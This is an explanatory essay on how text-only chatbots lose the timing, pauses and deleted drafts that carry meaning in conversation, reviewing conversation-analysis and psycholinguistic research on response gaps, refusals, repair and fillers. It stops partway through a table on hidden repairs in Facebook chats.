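# What text-only conversational AI loses by ignoring timing and silence

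## What does a chatbot receive when someone types to it, and what is left out?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. In text-only use, the model normally receives only the finished message. It usually receives no information about how long the person waited before answering, where they stopped while typing, what they deleted, or whether they fell silent afterwards.

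In spoken conversation, people rely on signs such as hesitation all the time. Linguists and sociologists, who study what hesitation means, can help answer whether losing these signs matters when someone types to a machine. Engineers can help by testing whether a model does better with the missing data. Using that data also raises a privacy question, because a company must record a person's hesitation to use it.

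### Turns, gaps and repairs

Much of the vocabulary comes from conversation analysis, which uses detailed transcripts of recorded, naturally occurring interaction to study how people organise talk. The sociologist Harvey Sacks developed it with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Jefferson devised a notation for details that ordinary transcripts leave out. In it, "(1.0)" marks a one-second silence, "(.)" marks a brief but noticeable one, and other symbols show overlap, loudness and stretched sounds. Analysts look at how each speaker treats what came just before, reasoning that an answer shows how the answerer understood the question.

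A *turn* is one person's contribution before another takes over. If Ana asks "Do you want to come to dinner on Friday?" and Ben answers "Yes, I'd love to", each has taken one turn. In a chatbot, each message or reply sent is a turn. A *gap* is the silence between one person's turn and the next person's, such as the half second between Ana's question and Ben's first word. A *pause* is a silence within one person's turn, as when Ben says "I'd love to", stops for a moment, and adds "if I can leave by ten". A break while typing a single message is also a pause. The nearest typed counterpart of the gap is the *reply delay*, the time between the arrival of a message and the sending of the answer. A gap ends at the first word of the answer, whereas a reply delay includes all the time spent composing it.

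Answers also differ in whether they go along with what the previous speaker sought. Ben's acceptance is a *preferred response*, while "Well, Friday's a bit difficult, my sister's staying" is a *dispreferred* one. The terms describe social expectation, not private wishes, so Ben may dread the dinner and still give the preferred response. Speakers tend to give preferred responses promptly and plainly, and dispreferred ones later and with more padding. *Self-repair* is a speaker or writer correcting or recasting their own words, as in "I'll be there at six, no, seven". If Ben says this aloud, Ana hears both times, but if he had typed the message and changed the six to a seven before sending it, she would have read only the seven.

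### An invented example

In an invented example, an assistant has drafted a user's resignation letter and asks, "Shall I send the resignation letter now?" The user waits 45 seconds, types "I'm not sure I", deletes it, and sends "ok yes". The model receives only the final message, without the pause or the deleted words.

Those words give permission, and a program that acts on them has done what the user asked. The wait and the deleted words might nevertheless mean any of the following:

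- The user doubts whether to resign at all, and either settled the doubt or gave up on expressing it.
- The user is sure about resigning and unsure about the letter, perhaps its tone or the leaving date.
- The user felt hurried by the question and went along with it.
- The sentence was heading somewhere harmless, such as "I'm not sure I gave you the right address", until the user looked up and saw that the address was right.
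- The user was rereading the letter. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, 45 seconds covers 180 words, which is a whole short letter.
- The phone rang.

Causes can also combine, as when a phone call causes the wait and real doubt causes the deletion. A careful human secretary who knew of the doubt would ask again before sending something so hard to take back, but asking again because of a phone call would be a nuisance. The user leaves the same trace whether the cause was doubt or a phone call.

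### The path of the message

While the user composes a message, the words are in a text box in an app or web page. The device registers each key press, and a browser sends the page's code a timestamped event for every press and release. At this point every sign in the example is available: the 45 seconds without a key press, the fourteen characters and their deletion. But apart from what the undo command can restore, the text box holds only the current text, so after the deletion it is empty again.

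Chat apps can react to text before the user sends it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for August 2026 describe suggestions in the Android app that change as the user types or deletes, and a rule that turns any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment. The software thus detects deletions and long pastes, but this doesn't mean that the language model receives a history of the editing.

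When the user presses send, the app transmits the text in the box, "ok yes", along with whatever the server needs to identify the account and the conversation. The app does not send the pauses or the deleted words, and they are lost unless a developer has written separate code to log them. The server can still record when the message arrived and calculate the reply delay by subtracting the time it delivered the question.

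The server usually drops that time at the next step, when it assembles a request for the model. Anthropic describes its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach Claude, as stateless by default, meaning that every request must include the full conversation so far. According to Anthropic's API reference, each message in that history must have a role, such as user or assistant, and content. The company also states there that the system will join consecutive messages from the same side into a single turn. If a user sends "ok" and then "yes" half a minute later, and the developer's request lists them as separate messages, the model gets one turn with both words in it.

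A chat template then wraps every message in markers that show who wrote it, and software converts the result into tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a language model operates. In Anthropic's sample request, the message "Hello, Claude" counts as twelve input tokens. That is more than two words and a comma should need, and the markers presumably account for the rest. Tokens have an order but no duration, so the end of the assistant's question and the start of "ok yes" are adjacent in the sequence whether a second or a month passed between them.

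The model produces its reply token by token and stops. If the user then stares at the screen in dismay, or closes the laptop, nothing happens on the model's side, because it does not run again until another request arrives. The next request may come from a new message or from something like a scheduled task. The silence in between never becomes an input. (Voice models that take in a continuous stream of sound differ here, since they keep running while nobody speaks.)

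### What products and interfaces pass on about time

Companies commonly supply a clock reading in the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which gives the instructions for one Claude model as of 9 November, contains one placeholder for the current date and time. It appears in a paragraph about the limits of the model's knowledge, to help the model estimate what may have changed since the end of May 2026. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses the same placeholder for the same purpose. Neither text includes message times, reply delays or anything about typing. A single reading can give a model the date and perhaps the hour, but measuring the time between messages requires at least two readings.

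The published prompts are incomplete evidence. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version per current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these publications, adds that Anthropic does not release the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. Timing data could therefore reach Claude through text that outsiders have not read. One existing channel is the reminder that, according to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic may append to a person's message to keep the model on track in long conversations.

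It is less clear what ChatGPT receives. *Expose Existing Message Timestamps to the Model and User* (2026), posted on OpenAI's forum that summer by the user rdarkb, pointed out that the service stores a time for every message and includes it in exported conversations, but the model behaves as if it had no access to it. It would place a discussion from the same morning "a few months ago". A reply signed Mark G. promised only to pass the idea on as a feature request. On 21 August, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had "a better sense of your local time" during a conversation. The announcement concerns the time of day and doesn't explain the mechanism. Either a fresh clock reading in the instructions or a time on every message would be consistent with it. A later edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*, runs to 30 November and doesn't announce that the model receives timestamps on individual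 messages.

A model called through an API may receive the date, or no information about time at all. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes text that OpenAI reportedly added to GPT-5 requests in August 2025, including the line "Current date: 2025-08-15". In a later thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer asks for a way to turn this off. Both are users' accounts, not company documentation. If they are right, the model in such an application receives the date, which is too coarse to reveal a wait of 45 seconds or even of an afternoon.

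Google leaves more to the developer. Its *Prompt design strategies* advises developers using Gemini 3 Flash to instruct the model to follow the current time provided, and to tell it that the year is 2026. The first instruction works only if someone provides the time. In *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, tanaikech (2025) found that the Gemini web app gave the correct date and time, but the API did so only when the request contained them. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the template itself may add a date. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy objected to this in Meta's Llama 3.1 because it made the model's output depend on the day it was run.

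*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "temporal blindness" for the default failure of agents (models that can use tools such as search or booking systems) to account for the time that passes between messages. Giving a model the time of each message takes little engineering. For open-weight models, the researchers edited the template to add the clock time after the marker that opens each message. For proprietary models, whose templates they could not access, they typed the time at the start of the message text. Any developer could do the same, so leaving out message times is a choice made in the software around the model. Having a timestamp does not guarantee that a model will use it well.

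### Five levels of detail

A system that did track timing could do so at very different levels of detail. The table applies five of these levels to the resignation example, using invented timings: the question arrives at 22:41:00, the user types nothing for 45 seconds, and then takes another 15 seconds to type "ok yes", including a false start.

| Level | What the system records | Record in the example |
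|---|---|---|
| 1. Message timestamps | When each message was sent or received | Question 22:41:00, answer 22:42:00 |
| 2. Reply delays | Time from a message's arrival to the sending of the answer | 60 seconds |
| 3. Summaries of composing | Totals for each message, such as composing time and number of deletions | 15 seconds, 20 characters typed, 14 deleted |
| 4. Key events without characters | The time of every press and release, and whether the key added text, deleted or sent | 14 text keys, 14 deletions, 6 text keys, send |
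| 5. Full log | Every key with its character, deleted and unsent text included | "I'm not sure I" typed and deleted, "ok yes" typed and sent |

Timestamps and delays are closely related, since subtracting one timestamp from the next gives the delay. A delay alone reveals less about the user, because it can show that they took a minute to reply but not that it was late in the evening. Cheng and colleagues tried both forms, giving models the clock time of each message and, in a variant, the elapsed time between messages. In the variant, the host system keeps track of the times and calculates the delay, so the model doesn't have to.

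The delay before a user's reply can include reading, thinking, typing and time away, and the total doesn't show how long each took. To produce realistic timestamps for their test conversations, Cheng and colleagues added together reading time proportional to the length of the assistant's last message, writing time proportional to the length of the user's answer, and a little random variation. Their simulated user never hesitates or leaves the room during these routine exchanges, whereas a real user could spend any time beyond reading and typing on either. It can also be unclear when the delay starts. Since October 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin an answer while it is still working and add findings later, so a person may be reading or making up their mind well before the reply is complete.

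Summaries of composing divide the delay into time before typing and time spent composing. If 15 seconds of a 60-second delay went to composing, 45 passed before the first key. The summaries also show that the user deleted more than they sent, although fourteen deletions might equally come from a clumsy typist fixing one letter at a time. Key events help distinguish the two because they preserve order. One unbroken run of fourteen characters, removed in full, looks like an abandoned opening rather than scattered typing errors. Only the full log, by far the most intrusive of the five records, contains the words "not sure". Even there, the deleted text stops before the verb, so the next words could have been "want to resign" or "gave you the right address".

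The three deeper levels also rest on the assumption that people produce their messages key by key, and many do not. One tap on a phone keyboard may insert a whole word, and a dictated message may involve no keys. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its programming tool, that proposes the user's next message in the text box and lets the user accept it by pressing Tab. If the user in the example had accepted a message this way, even a complete key log might have contained only two key presses, one to accept the assistant's wording and one to send it.

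## What does a delay before an answer mean in spoken conversation?

In recorded conversation, the most common gap between speakers is about 200 to 300 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to say a syllable or two, so if Ben takes half a second to answer Ana's dinner invitation, he is already a little slow. A full second of silence stands out by comparison. Long silences are associated with refusals, but also with half-hearted acceptances, and people fall silent for many reasons besides reluctance. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one conversation analysts have long made, that a one-second silence warns the listener of an unwelcome answer.

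### Why the ordinary gap is so short

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson set out the rules behind this timing in 1974. A speaker may select who talks next, for example by asking them a question, and that person should then start. If the speaker selects nobody, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the original speaker may go on. They also observed that people mostly talk one at a time and that changes of speaker usually involve little or no silence. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, checked this against 348 telephone calls in English, about 38 hours of talk. Both people spoke at once for only 3.8% of the time. Overlaps occurred at 30% of the changes of speaker but most often lasted only around a tenth of a second.

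A person who answers after 200 ms must have started preparing while the other person was still talking, because speech takes longer than that to prepare. In picture-naming experiments, people need about 600 ms from seeing an object to starting to say its name. They spend roughly 175 ms settling what to name, 75 ms finding the word and 350 ms working out its sounds and how to pronounce them. Describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball, takes about 1,500 ms to prepare.

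Levinson and Torreira also describe a quiz experiment in which Levinson and two other researchers observed this. The decisive clue came early in some questions ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and at the end in others. In both cases, recordings of brain activity showed signs of speech preparation within half a second of the clue.

Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund objected in 2010 that more than 40% of the speaker changes in their recordings took longer than 200 ms, which is long enough for the next speaker to react to the silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that this underestimates how long a reaction takes. Some consonants contain nearly 200 ms of silence, so a listener needs about that long to recognise that the other person has stopped. Choosing between two ready-made responses then takes another 350 ms, for a total of 550 ms, but 70 to 82% of speaker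 changes in the same recordings happened within 500 ms.

Because of this head start, a person who answers a simple question after a full second has usually had that second plus part of the question to prepare. Either they started preparing late, they took unusually long, or they had an answer ready and held it back. All three delays sound the same, but only the last is reluctance in the ordinary sense.

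### Faster confirmations in ten languages

The best-known comparison across languages is by Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*. They used video recordings of informal conversation in ten languages, some of them unwritten, to measure the time from the end of each yes/no question to the start of the response. A nod or an audible breath counted as a start, and a response that began before the question ended got a negative value.

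The average delay before an answer was 208 ms across all the languages. Japanese speakers were fastest, at 7 ms, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469 ms, with English speakers at 236 ms. Every language's average was within about a quarter of a second of the overall average.

Confirmations came faster on average than disconfirmations, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the ten languages. In all ten, answers came faster than non-answers such as "I don't know". *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review that covers these results, also reports that responses came sooner when the asker was looking at the other person and when the response included a visible movement such as a nod.

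These figures are averages, so a few very late answers could make the average "no" slower than the average "yes" even if most people say "no" just as promptly. The figures therefore don't show whether a typical refusal comes late, which a listener would need to know to predict an answer from a silence.

### The good cook

Conversation analysts had attached a meaning to late answers well before anyone compared the timing of answers in ten languages. Anita Pomerantz published their standard example in 1984. One speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker asks, "Nothing special?", and the other replies "No" and explains that everybody takes their turns.

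The first question is worded to invite a "yes", the preferred response. After the silence, the asker rewords it so that "no" would agree with her. She seems to have taken the silence as a sign that a "no" was coming and made that answer easier to give. Under the turn-taking rules, the first speaker may continue when the person selected to speak next does not start. In another recorded call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday "by any chance", waits almost two seconds, and then answers his own question with "Probably not".

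In 2002, Steven Clayman concluded from cases like these that people may hear any delay, even plain silence, as the first step towards disagreement or rejection. But analysts choose such examples because they are striking. The examples show that a speaker can treat a silence as a sign of a coming "no", but not how often a silence of that length precedes one.

### What 195 answers showed

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) examines 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions. The responses come from 185 recorded telephone calls, many of them the same calls that conversation analysts had drawn their examples from. Kendrick and Torreira counted a response as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and as a refusal otherwise. For example, they counted "You're a real sweetheart", in answer to an invitation, as a refusal because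 the speaker thanks without accepting. There were 123 acceptances and 72 refusals.

In one study, the most common delay between the end of a question and the first word of the answer was about 250 ms for both acceptances and refusals, so a typical refusal did not come late. But 25% of refusals came after about 700 ms, compared with only 8.9% of acceptances, which works out to 18 refusals and 11 acceptances.

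Whether refusals come later than acceptances depends on what counts as the start of an answer. People often breathe in before refusing, sometimes while the other person is still finishing. If that breath counts as the start, the most common timing for refusals is about 50 ms *earlier* than for acceptances. If the answer starts at the first word of substance, after fillers such as "well" and "um", refusals peak at about 600 ms and acceptances at about 300 ms. So during much of the delay that analysts had noticed in refusals, the speaker is already making sounds but hasn't yet got to the point.

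Kendrick and Torreira also sorted the answers by turn format. Some acceptances come with conditions or audible reluctance. One woman, asked whether Sunday would be all right, waits 563 ms and says "Yes, as far as I know", because she still has to check with her husband. Some refusals are quite flat. When a speaker offers a friend frozen fruit as a small repayment for a favour, the friend interrupts to say that she doesn't want anything. A prompt refusal is gracious here, because hesitating might suggest that she had hoped for a reward.

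| Kind of answer | Number | Commonest timing | Later than 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 9 |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 17 |
| Flat refusal | 18 | 50 ms before the question ends | 1 |

(The counts in the last column follow from the percentages that Kendrick and Torreira give.)

The delay before an answer was more closely related to the answer's form than to whether it was an acceptance or a refusal. Of the answers that began between 150 and 300 ms after the question, 76% were plain in form. The share dropped to 42% just above 300 ms and to 15% after 600 ms. A somewhat longer gap than usual therefore makes a simple "yes" less likely, but the answer may be either a "yes" with conditions or a "no" with excuses.

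In Kendrick and Torreira's data, 11 of the 29 answers that came after 700 ms were acceptances, so a listener who took every such silence for a refusal would have been wrong more than a third of the time. These counts are less one-sided than their statement at one point that very late answers are refusals "with very few exceptions". Plain acceptances, however, were rare after such a long gap, with only two among the 29 answers.

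The sample contains few late answers, so the 700 ms boundary is approximate. Kendrick and Torreira also excluded 33 exchanges in which the asker added something after a silence, or in which the speakers cleared up another point before the answer, because neither kind allows a clean measurement. They would have excluded Pomerantz's exchange for this reason, and also because it concerns a fact, not a plan. Askers presumably step in most often when a silence feels ominous, so the sample may be missing some of the silences that most clearly led to a "no".

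Conversation analysts traditionally time silences by ear, relative to the pace of the talk, and a stopwatch might miss what people in the conversation perceive. Gail Jefferson had timed about three quarters of these exchanges by ear in her own transcripts. Her times were shorter than the computer's but followed them closely, and they showed the same overlap between acceptances and refusals, so the overlap was not a result of timing by computer.

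### How listeners hear a late answer

Listeners draw conclusions from a delay before an answer. Felicia Roberts, Alexander Francis and Melanie Morgan showed this in 2006 with acted telephone calls in which one person made a request, such as for a lift, and the other agreed ("Sure!"). They set the gap before the answer to 0, 600 or 1,200 ms and asked participants to rate on a six-point scale how willing the person agreeing was. The longer the gap, the less willing that person seemed. The silence alone changed how people heard the acceptance, and a transcript without timings would be the same for all three versions.

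In a later experiment, which Kendrick and Torreira also describe, Roberts and Francis varied the gap from 200 to 1,200 ms in 100 ms steps. Ratings did not differ reliably between 200 and 700 ms, then fell between 700 and 800 ms. That drop is close to where refusals overtook acceptances in the telephone calls, which suggests that listeners' judgements follow the pattern of the talk they grow up with. But participants gave their ratings after hearing the "sure", so the ratings cannot show whether a silence changes what people expect to hear next.

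Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, tested listeners' expectations directly by recording their brains' electrical activity. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from real Dutch telephone calls. After each, they inserted either 300 or 1,000 ms of background noise from the same call, then a "ja" (yes) or "nee" (no) from elsewhere in the recordings. As 32 Dutch speakers listened, the researchers measured the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical signal about 400 ms after a word begins, which is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before.

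After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes", as if listeners had been expecting agreement. After the long gap, the difference disappeared. The researchers used the same questions and answers with both gaps, so only the silence could have changed the expectation.

However, a second of silence only stopped listeners from expecting "yes" more than "no"; it did not make them expect a refusal. If it had, a late "yes" should have surprised them more than a late "no", but it did not. This fits the telephone calls fairly well, where both kinds of answer remained common after a long gap. Another brain response, later and towards the front of the head, differed between "no" and "yes" after either gap. Bögels and colleagues suggest that it reflects the social harm of refusing without an excuse, which sounds rude.

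The statistical support is moderate. Gap length had a significant effect on the N400 in the window the researchers had chosen in advance, 300 to 500 ms after the word began, but the effect was only marginally significant over the whole second. The participants were also overhearing strangers and had no stake in the answer. The effect might well be stronger in someone waiting for a reply that matters to them.

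Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2019), in *Conversational expectations get revised as response latencies unfold*, then studied brain activity during the silence itself. They reused the recordings, but first showed another 32 listeners a cartoon with speech and thought balloons that gave away the coming answer. For instance, one character might be thinking that next week suited her because her new job would be less hectic by then. The listeners then heard the question and a gap. Between about 400 and 500 ms into the long gaps, their brain activity differed according to the answer they expected. The researchers interpret this to mean that people waiting for a "yes" get ready for it sooner than people waiting for a "no".

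An experiment by Bögels and colleagues suggests that listeners revise their expectations while a silence is still going on. But the difference supporting this appeared only when the researchers narrowed the analysis to the window from 300 to 500 ms. Every gap in the experiment lasted either 300 or 1,000 ms, so participants could have learned that any silence longer than 300 ms would last 1,000. The researchers call the effects very subtle and ask for replication.

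### Other reasons for a delay

Someone who answers a factual question late may just be searching their memory. Earlier experiments reviewed by Bögels and colleagues found that people take longer over answers they are less confident about, and that listeners notice this. Bögels and colleagues separate such cases from requests and invitations, which call for a commitment rather than a fact. This distinction is useful, but everyday questions often call for both. To say whether he can come on Friday, Ben has to remember what else is happening that day, and the second he takes to remember is no evidence of how much he wants to come.

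A delay may also mean that the answer is hard to put into words. Meyer, Alday and colleagues (2018), in *Working Together*, found that people in a laboratory answered yes/no questions faster when the answer was easy to plan. Questions with words like "what" or "why" get slower answers than yes/no questions, according to Levinson and Torreira, and longer answers need more preparation. A refusal with an excuse or an acceptance with a condition is longer and more complicated than "sure", so some of the delay in the telephone calls may be the time it takes to put the sentence together. Kendrick and Torreira's finding that delay varies with the format of the answer fits both this explanation and the view that speakers delay out of tact.

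A delay before an answer may make listeners suspect a lie. For *Slow Lies*, Ziano and Wang (2021) ran fourteen experiments with 7,565 participants and found that people judged slower answers to be less sincere. In one of their examples, a friend pauses slightly before praising a dish you cooked. The suspicion has some basis, since older studies found longer silences before lies than before true statements. But an innocent suspect who stops to think also answers slowly, and Ziano and Wang warn that investigators or jurors could mistake this for guilt. People may also delay before an honest but damaging answer. In 2013 a Toronto city councillor asked the mayor, Rob Ford, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the previous two years. Ford was silent for eight seconds before saying, "Yes I have."

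What counts as a long delay may also vary between languages. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, cites an average gap of 750 ms between question and answer, based on 62 cases. That is about 50% longer than the slowest average in the ten-language comparison. It is also longer than the 700 ms after which refusals outnumbered acceptances in the English calls, so a listener who applied the English pattern to Garrwa speakers would take the delay before an ordinary answer as a sign of trouble. The figure comes from a small set of recordings, and the study urges caution about cultural differences.

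A culture's reputation for long silences is a poor guide to how long its speakers pause between turns. Danish had the slowest average of the ten languages that Stivers and colleagues compared, but that average was under half a second. People in the Nordic countries are said to leave long silences between turns, though *The Origin of Protoconversation* notes that nobody had measured this systematically in the work it cites. Estimates of the general norm also vary with the sample. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, reports a more recent study of 24 languages with an average gap of only 59 ms.

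People seem to differ more in how long they pause before answering than in how they judge such pauses. Roberts and colleagues found that longer gaps lowered ratings among speakers of Italian and Japanese as well as American English. According to the University of Vienna's *The Sound of Silence* (2025), Theresa Matzinger and colleagues also found that people from different cultural backgrounds judged helpfulness, knowledge and confidence similarly. Listeners can still allow for who is speaking, since a person answering in a second language may need more time. In an earlier experiment by Matzinger's group, summarised in the University of Vienna's *Can you make me a coffee?* (2023), people judged delays by native and non-native speakers differently, though not on every topic.

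Even for one person, the normal delay before an answer varies. People adjust to the timing of whoever they are talking to, and they respond faster on the telephone than face to face. To tell whether a second of silence is long for Ben, Ana would need to know how quickly he usually answers this kind of question from her in this setting. She often knows roughly, and she can also go by his tone of voice and his next words.

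She can also test her guess by saying it aloud, as the asker did in Pomerantz's example. Analysts usually present that guess as correct because the answer was "no". But the rest of the reply, that everybody takes their turns, suggests a different problem from the one she guessed. If everyone took turns cooking, there was no single cook to praise or criticise, and the person answering may have spent the 1.7 seconds working out how to answer a question that didn't fit.

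## What do hesitations and self-corrections tell a listener, and what becomes of them in typing?

Readers never see what a writer deletes before sending, so typing hides some kinds of self-correction more than others. In recorded Facebook chats between friends, the corrections that reached the other person generally fixed slips such as a missing letter, while writers made changes to what they were asking or implying before sending. Speaking to a chatbot instead of typing may not help, because speech-to-text software often drops fillers and tidies up restarts.

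### Who notices a problem and who fixes it

Conversation analysts use the word *repair* for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose this word over "correction" in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) because often nothing is wrong. One of their speakers says "the bell r-", breaks off, and continues with "the doorbell rang", although "the bell rang" would have been fine. Other speakers are just searching for a name.

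The speaker usually both starts a repair, by showing that there is a problem, and completes it. But a listener can also start a repair that the speaker completes. In one recording, Ken asks whether Al is here today and Dan says yes. Two seconds later Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was." A speaker who can't remember a name may also start a repair that the listener completes by supplying the name. Outright correction by the listener is much less common than self-correction.

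Speakers get the first chances to repair their words, during the turn or just after it, before the listener has said anything. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem. They often wait slightly longer than usual and then tend to ask something like "who?", which lets the speaker make the correction. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" has the same sense as in "preferred response".

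In *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, Kendrick (2015) used just over nine hours of English conversation on video to time 169 turns in which a listener questioned or corrected what had just been said. The most common gap before these turns was about 700 ms, compared with 100 to 300 ms for turns in general. Some of the extra time gives the speaker a chance to fix the problem first, but listeners also use it to work out what they heard or to pull a puzzled face. A gap long enough to suggest a refusal may therefore mean that the listener is about to say "what?". Kendrick also found that the few outright corrections tended to come without delay, which fits poorly with the idea that people hold back from correcting each other.

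People routinely start repairs when talking to each other. They did so every two and a half minutes in Kendrick's recordings. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a figure of once every 1.4 minutes, as well as research showing that people start fewer repairs when they know they are addressing an artificial agent.

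### What the abandoned words reveal

In a recording that Schegloff and colleagues use, Naomi is on her way home with several other people. She begins "But could we-", stops, and asks "could I stay up?" The abandoned "we" suggests that she had started to ask for somebody else as well, which a listener couldn't tell from the finished question alone. But "could we" might also have been the start of a different request.

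*Chatting Online* (Meredith, 2014) analyses a longer case from a telephone call. Donny's car has stalled, and he tells Marsha that he has to open up the bank in Brentwood, but he doesn't ask for help. Marsha begins "I know you want", stops, tries "I would", and stops again. Then she says "and I would, but", replaces "but" with "except", and explains that she has to leave in about five minutes.

A tidy version of Marsha's reply would be "I would, except I've got to leave in about five minutes." It keeps the refusal, the reason and the goodwill, and it still shows that Marsha has recognised a request, since "I would" makes little sense otherwise. But it doesn't show that she nearly put Donny's request into words for him, or that she restarted three times before refusing. Donny might hear those restarts as sympathy or embarrassment, but they might also come from Marsha working out, as she spoke,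 whether she had time to help.

Abandoned words can contain information missing from the final version, as with Naomi, or mostly show the effort behind it, as with Marsha. In both cases, the listener has to guess how the speaker would have finished.

### What "uh" and "um" do

Kirjavainen and colleagues (2021) cite earlier counts of about 2 to 6 fillers per 100 words of spontaneous speech. The main evidence in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) is a set of British conversations with 3,904 fillers in 170,000 words, or 2.3 per 100. People leaving messages on answering machines produced 6.4 per 100, which doesn't fit well with the old idea that speakers use fillers to prevent interruptions, since an answering machine doesn't interrupt.

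Clark and Fox Tree propose that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words that speakers use to announce a delay, "uh" for a short one and "um" for a longer one. In the British conversations, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. They got the idea from an earlier experiment in which 25 students each answered 40 factual questions, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. Students who said "um" took an average of 8.8 seconds to answer, compared with 2.7 seconds for those who said "uh" and 2.2 seconds for those who said neither. The students apparently had some sense of how long it would take to find an answer before they found it.

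On this view, what else a filler conveys depends on the situation. At the end of an interview in the same recordings, an applicant says that she now has to see "the uh", and the interviewer supplies the title of the person she is looking for. Her filler serves as an invitation to speak, but in other situations a filler may serve as a request to wait.

The main objection is that fillers are only symptoms. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt argued in 1989 that "uh" comes out when a speaker runs into trouble and otherwise means nothing. In 2005 Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal measured the pauses in six interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most fillers had no silence after them, and the silences that did follow were about as long after "uh" as after "um".

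The linguist Mark Liberman repeated the test on a collection of telephone calls about a hundred times larger, in Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*. Silence followed 74% of the "ums" and 49% of the "uhs", which supports Clark and Fox Tree. But the silences after the two words were almost identical in length, which supports their critics. A listener who hears "um" rather than "uh" can therefore expect a silence with more confidence, but can't predict much about how long it will last.

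Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied that the filler is itself part of the delay, and "um" takes longer to say. They also separated silences between clauses, where people normally stop to plan, from silences within them. Within clauses, speakers marked 4% of the shortest silences with "um" and 21% of the longest, while for "uh" the share rose only from 4% to 10%. Their best argument is that speakers often run "the" and "uh" together as "thee-yuh", so they must have planned the "uh" before finishing the "the".

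This shows that speakers plan at least some fillers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fillers are an automatic symptom. It doesn't show that speakers produce them for the listener's benefit. Ian Finlayson and Martin Corley found in 2012 that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than when speaking alone, though a signal meant for a listener should presumably be more frequent when one is present.

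A listener can learn from a filler whether or not the speaker means to produce it. In 2008 Corley and Stewart doubted that speakers produce fillers intentionally, but they accepted that listeners are highly sensitive to them. According to Clark and Fox Tree, most of the studies they relied on, which measured reaction times, eye movements and brain activity, found that listeners take account of "uh" and "um". *The Processing of Filled Pause Disfluencies in the Visual World* (Bailey and Ferreira, 2007) also cites several experiments suggesting that fillers inform comprehension. Fillers are informative because people produce more of them before answers they are unsure of and hesitate more before words that are hard to predict. They don't necessarily slow the listener down, either. *Jean Fox Tree*, UC Santa Cruz's profile of the psychologist, describes experiments with recordings of real talk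 in which "That was a bit um confusing" took no longer to understand than the same sentence without the "um".

The difference between signal and symptom matters more in typing, because a symptom of trouble in speaking has no reason to appear on the screen, while anyone can type a word. One reader of Liberman's post objected that he had typed that driver's education in China was maybe "more, um, intensive" than in America. Another reader replied that this only imitates a search for a word, to be ironic. That seems right, because the writer chose to type the "um". A reader can learn something about tone from it, but little about whether the writer was really stuck.

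### Repairs that the reader never sees

Chat logs contain few self-repairs, and some earlier researchers concluded that people hardly make them online. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, instead studied screen recordings of one-to-one Facebook chats between friends. They distinguish *message construction repair*, which a writer makes before sending and only they see, from *visible repair*, which both people can see. Meredith's thesis, based on the same research, gives many examples.

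In one example, Joe is telling a friend, whom the thesis calls Isla, about a drunken night out. Isla types a message asking where he was and betting that he can't remember a thing. She then deletes it and sends "oh dar", which she corrects to "oh dear". The deleted message would have invited Joe to tell the story, but "oh dear" barely encourages him to go on.

Joe had also waited 83 seconds for those two words, and might reasonably have thought Isla was bored or disapproving. The recording shows that she spent 44 of those seconds chatting with two other people, then wrote a livelier reply and withdrew it, though it doesn't show why. If Joe had seen only a record of the delay, he would have had a reason to worry that the deleted text could have countered.

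The self-corrections that recipients see are less interesting. Callum congratulates someone, through Isla, on "a ew pb" (a new personal best). Isla writes "wait wait wait", and Callum sends "new". Isla had shown no trouble understanding him. His correction comes after her message only because he couldn't see that she was about to send one.

Meredith found that visible repairs generally corrected errors of this kind. Changes to the purpose or tone of a message appeared only in the hidden ones, alongside plenty of spelling corrections:

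| Typed, then deleted | Sent instead | What changed |
|---|---|---|
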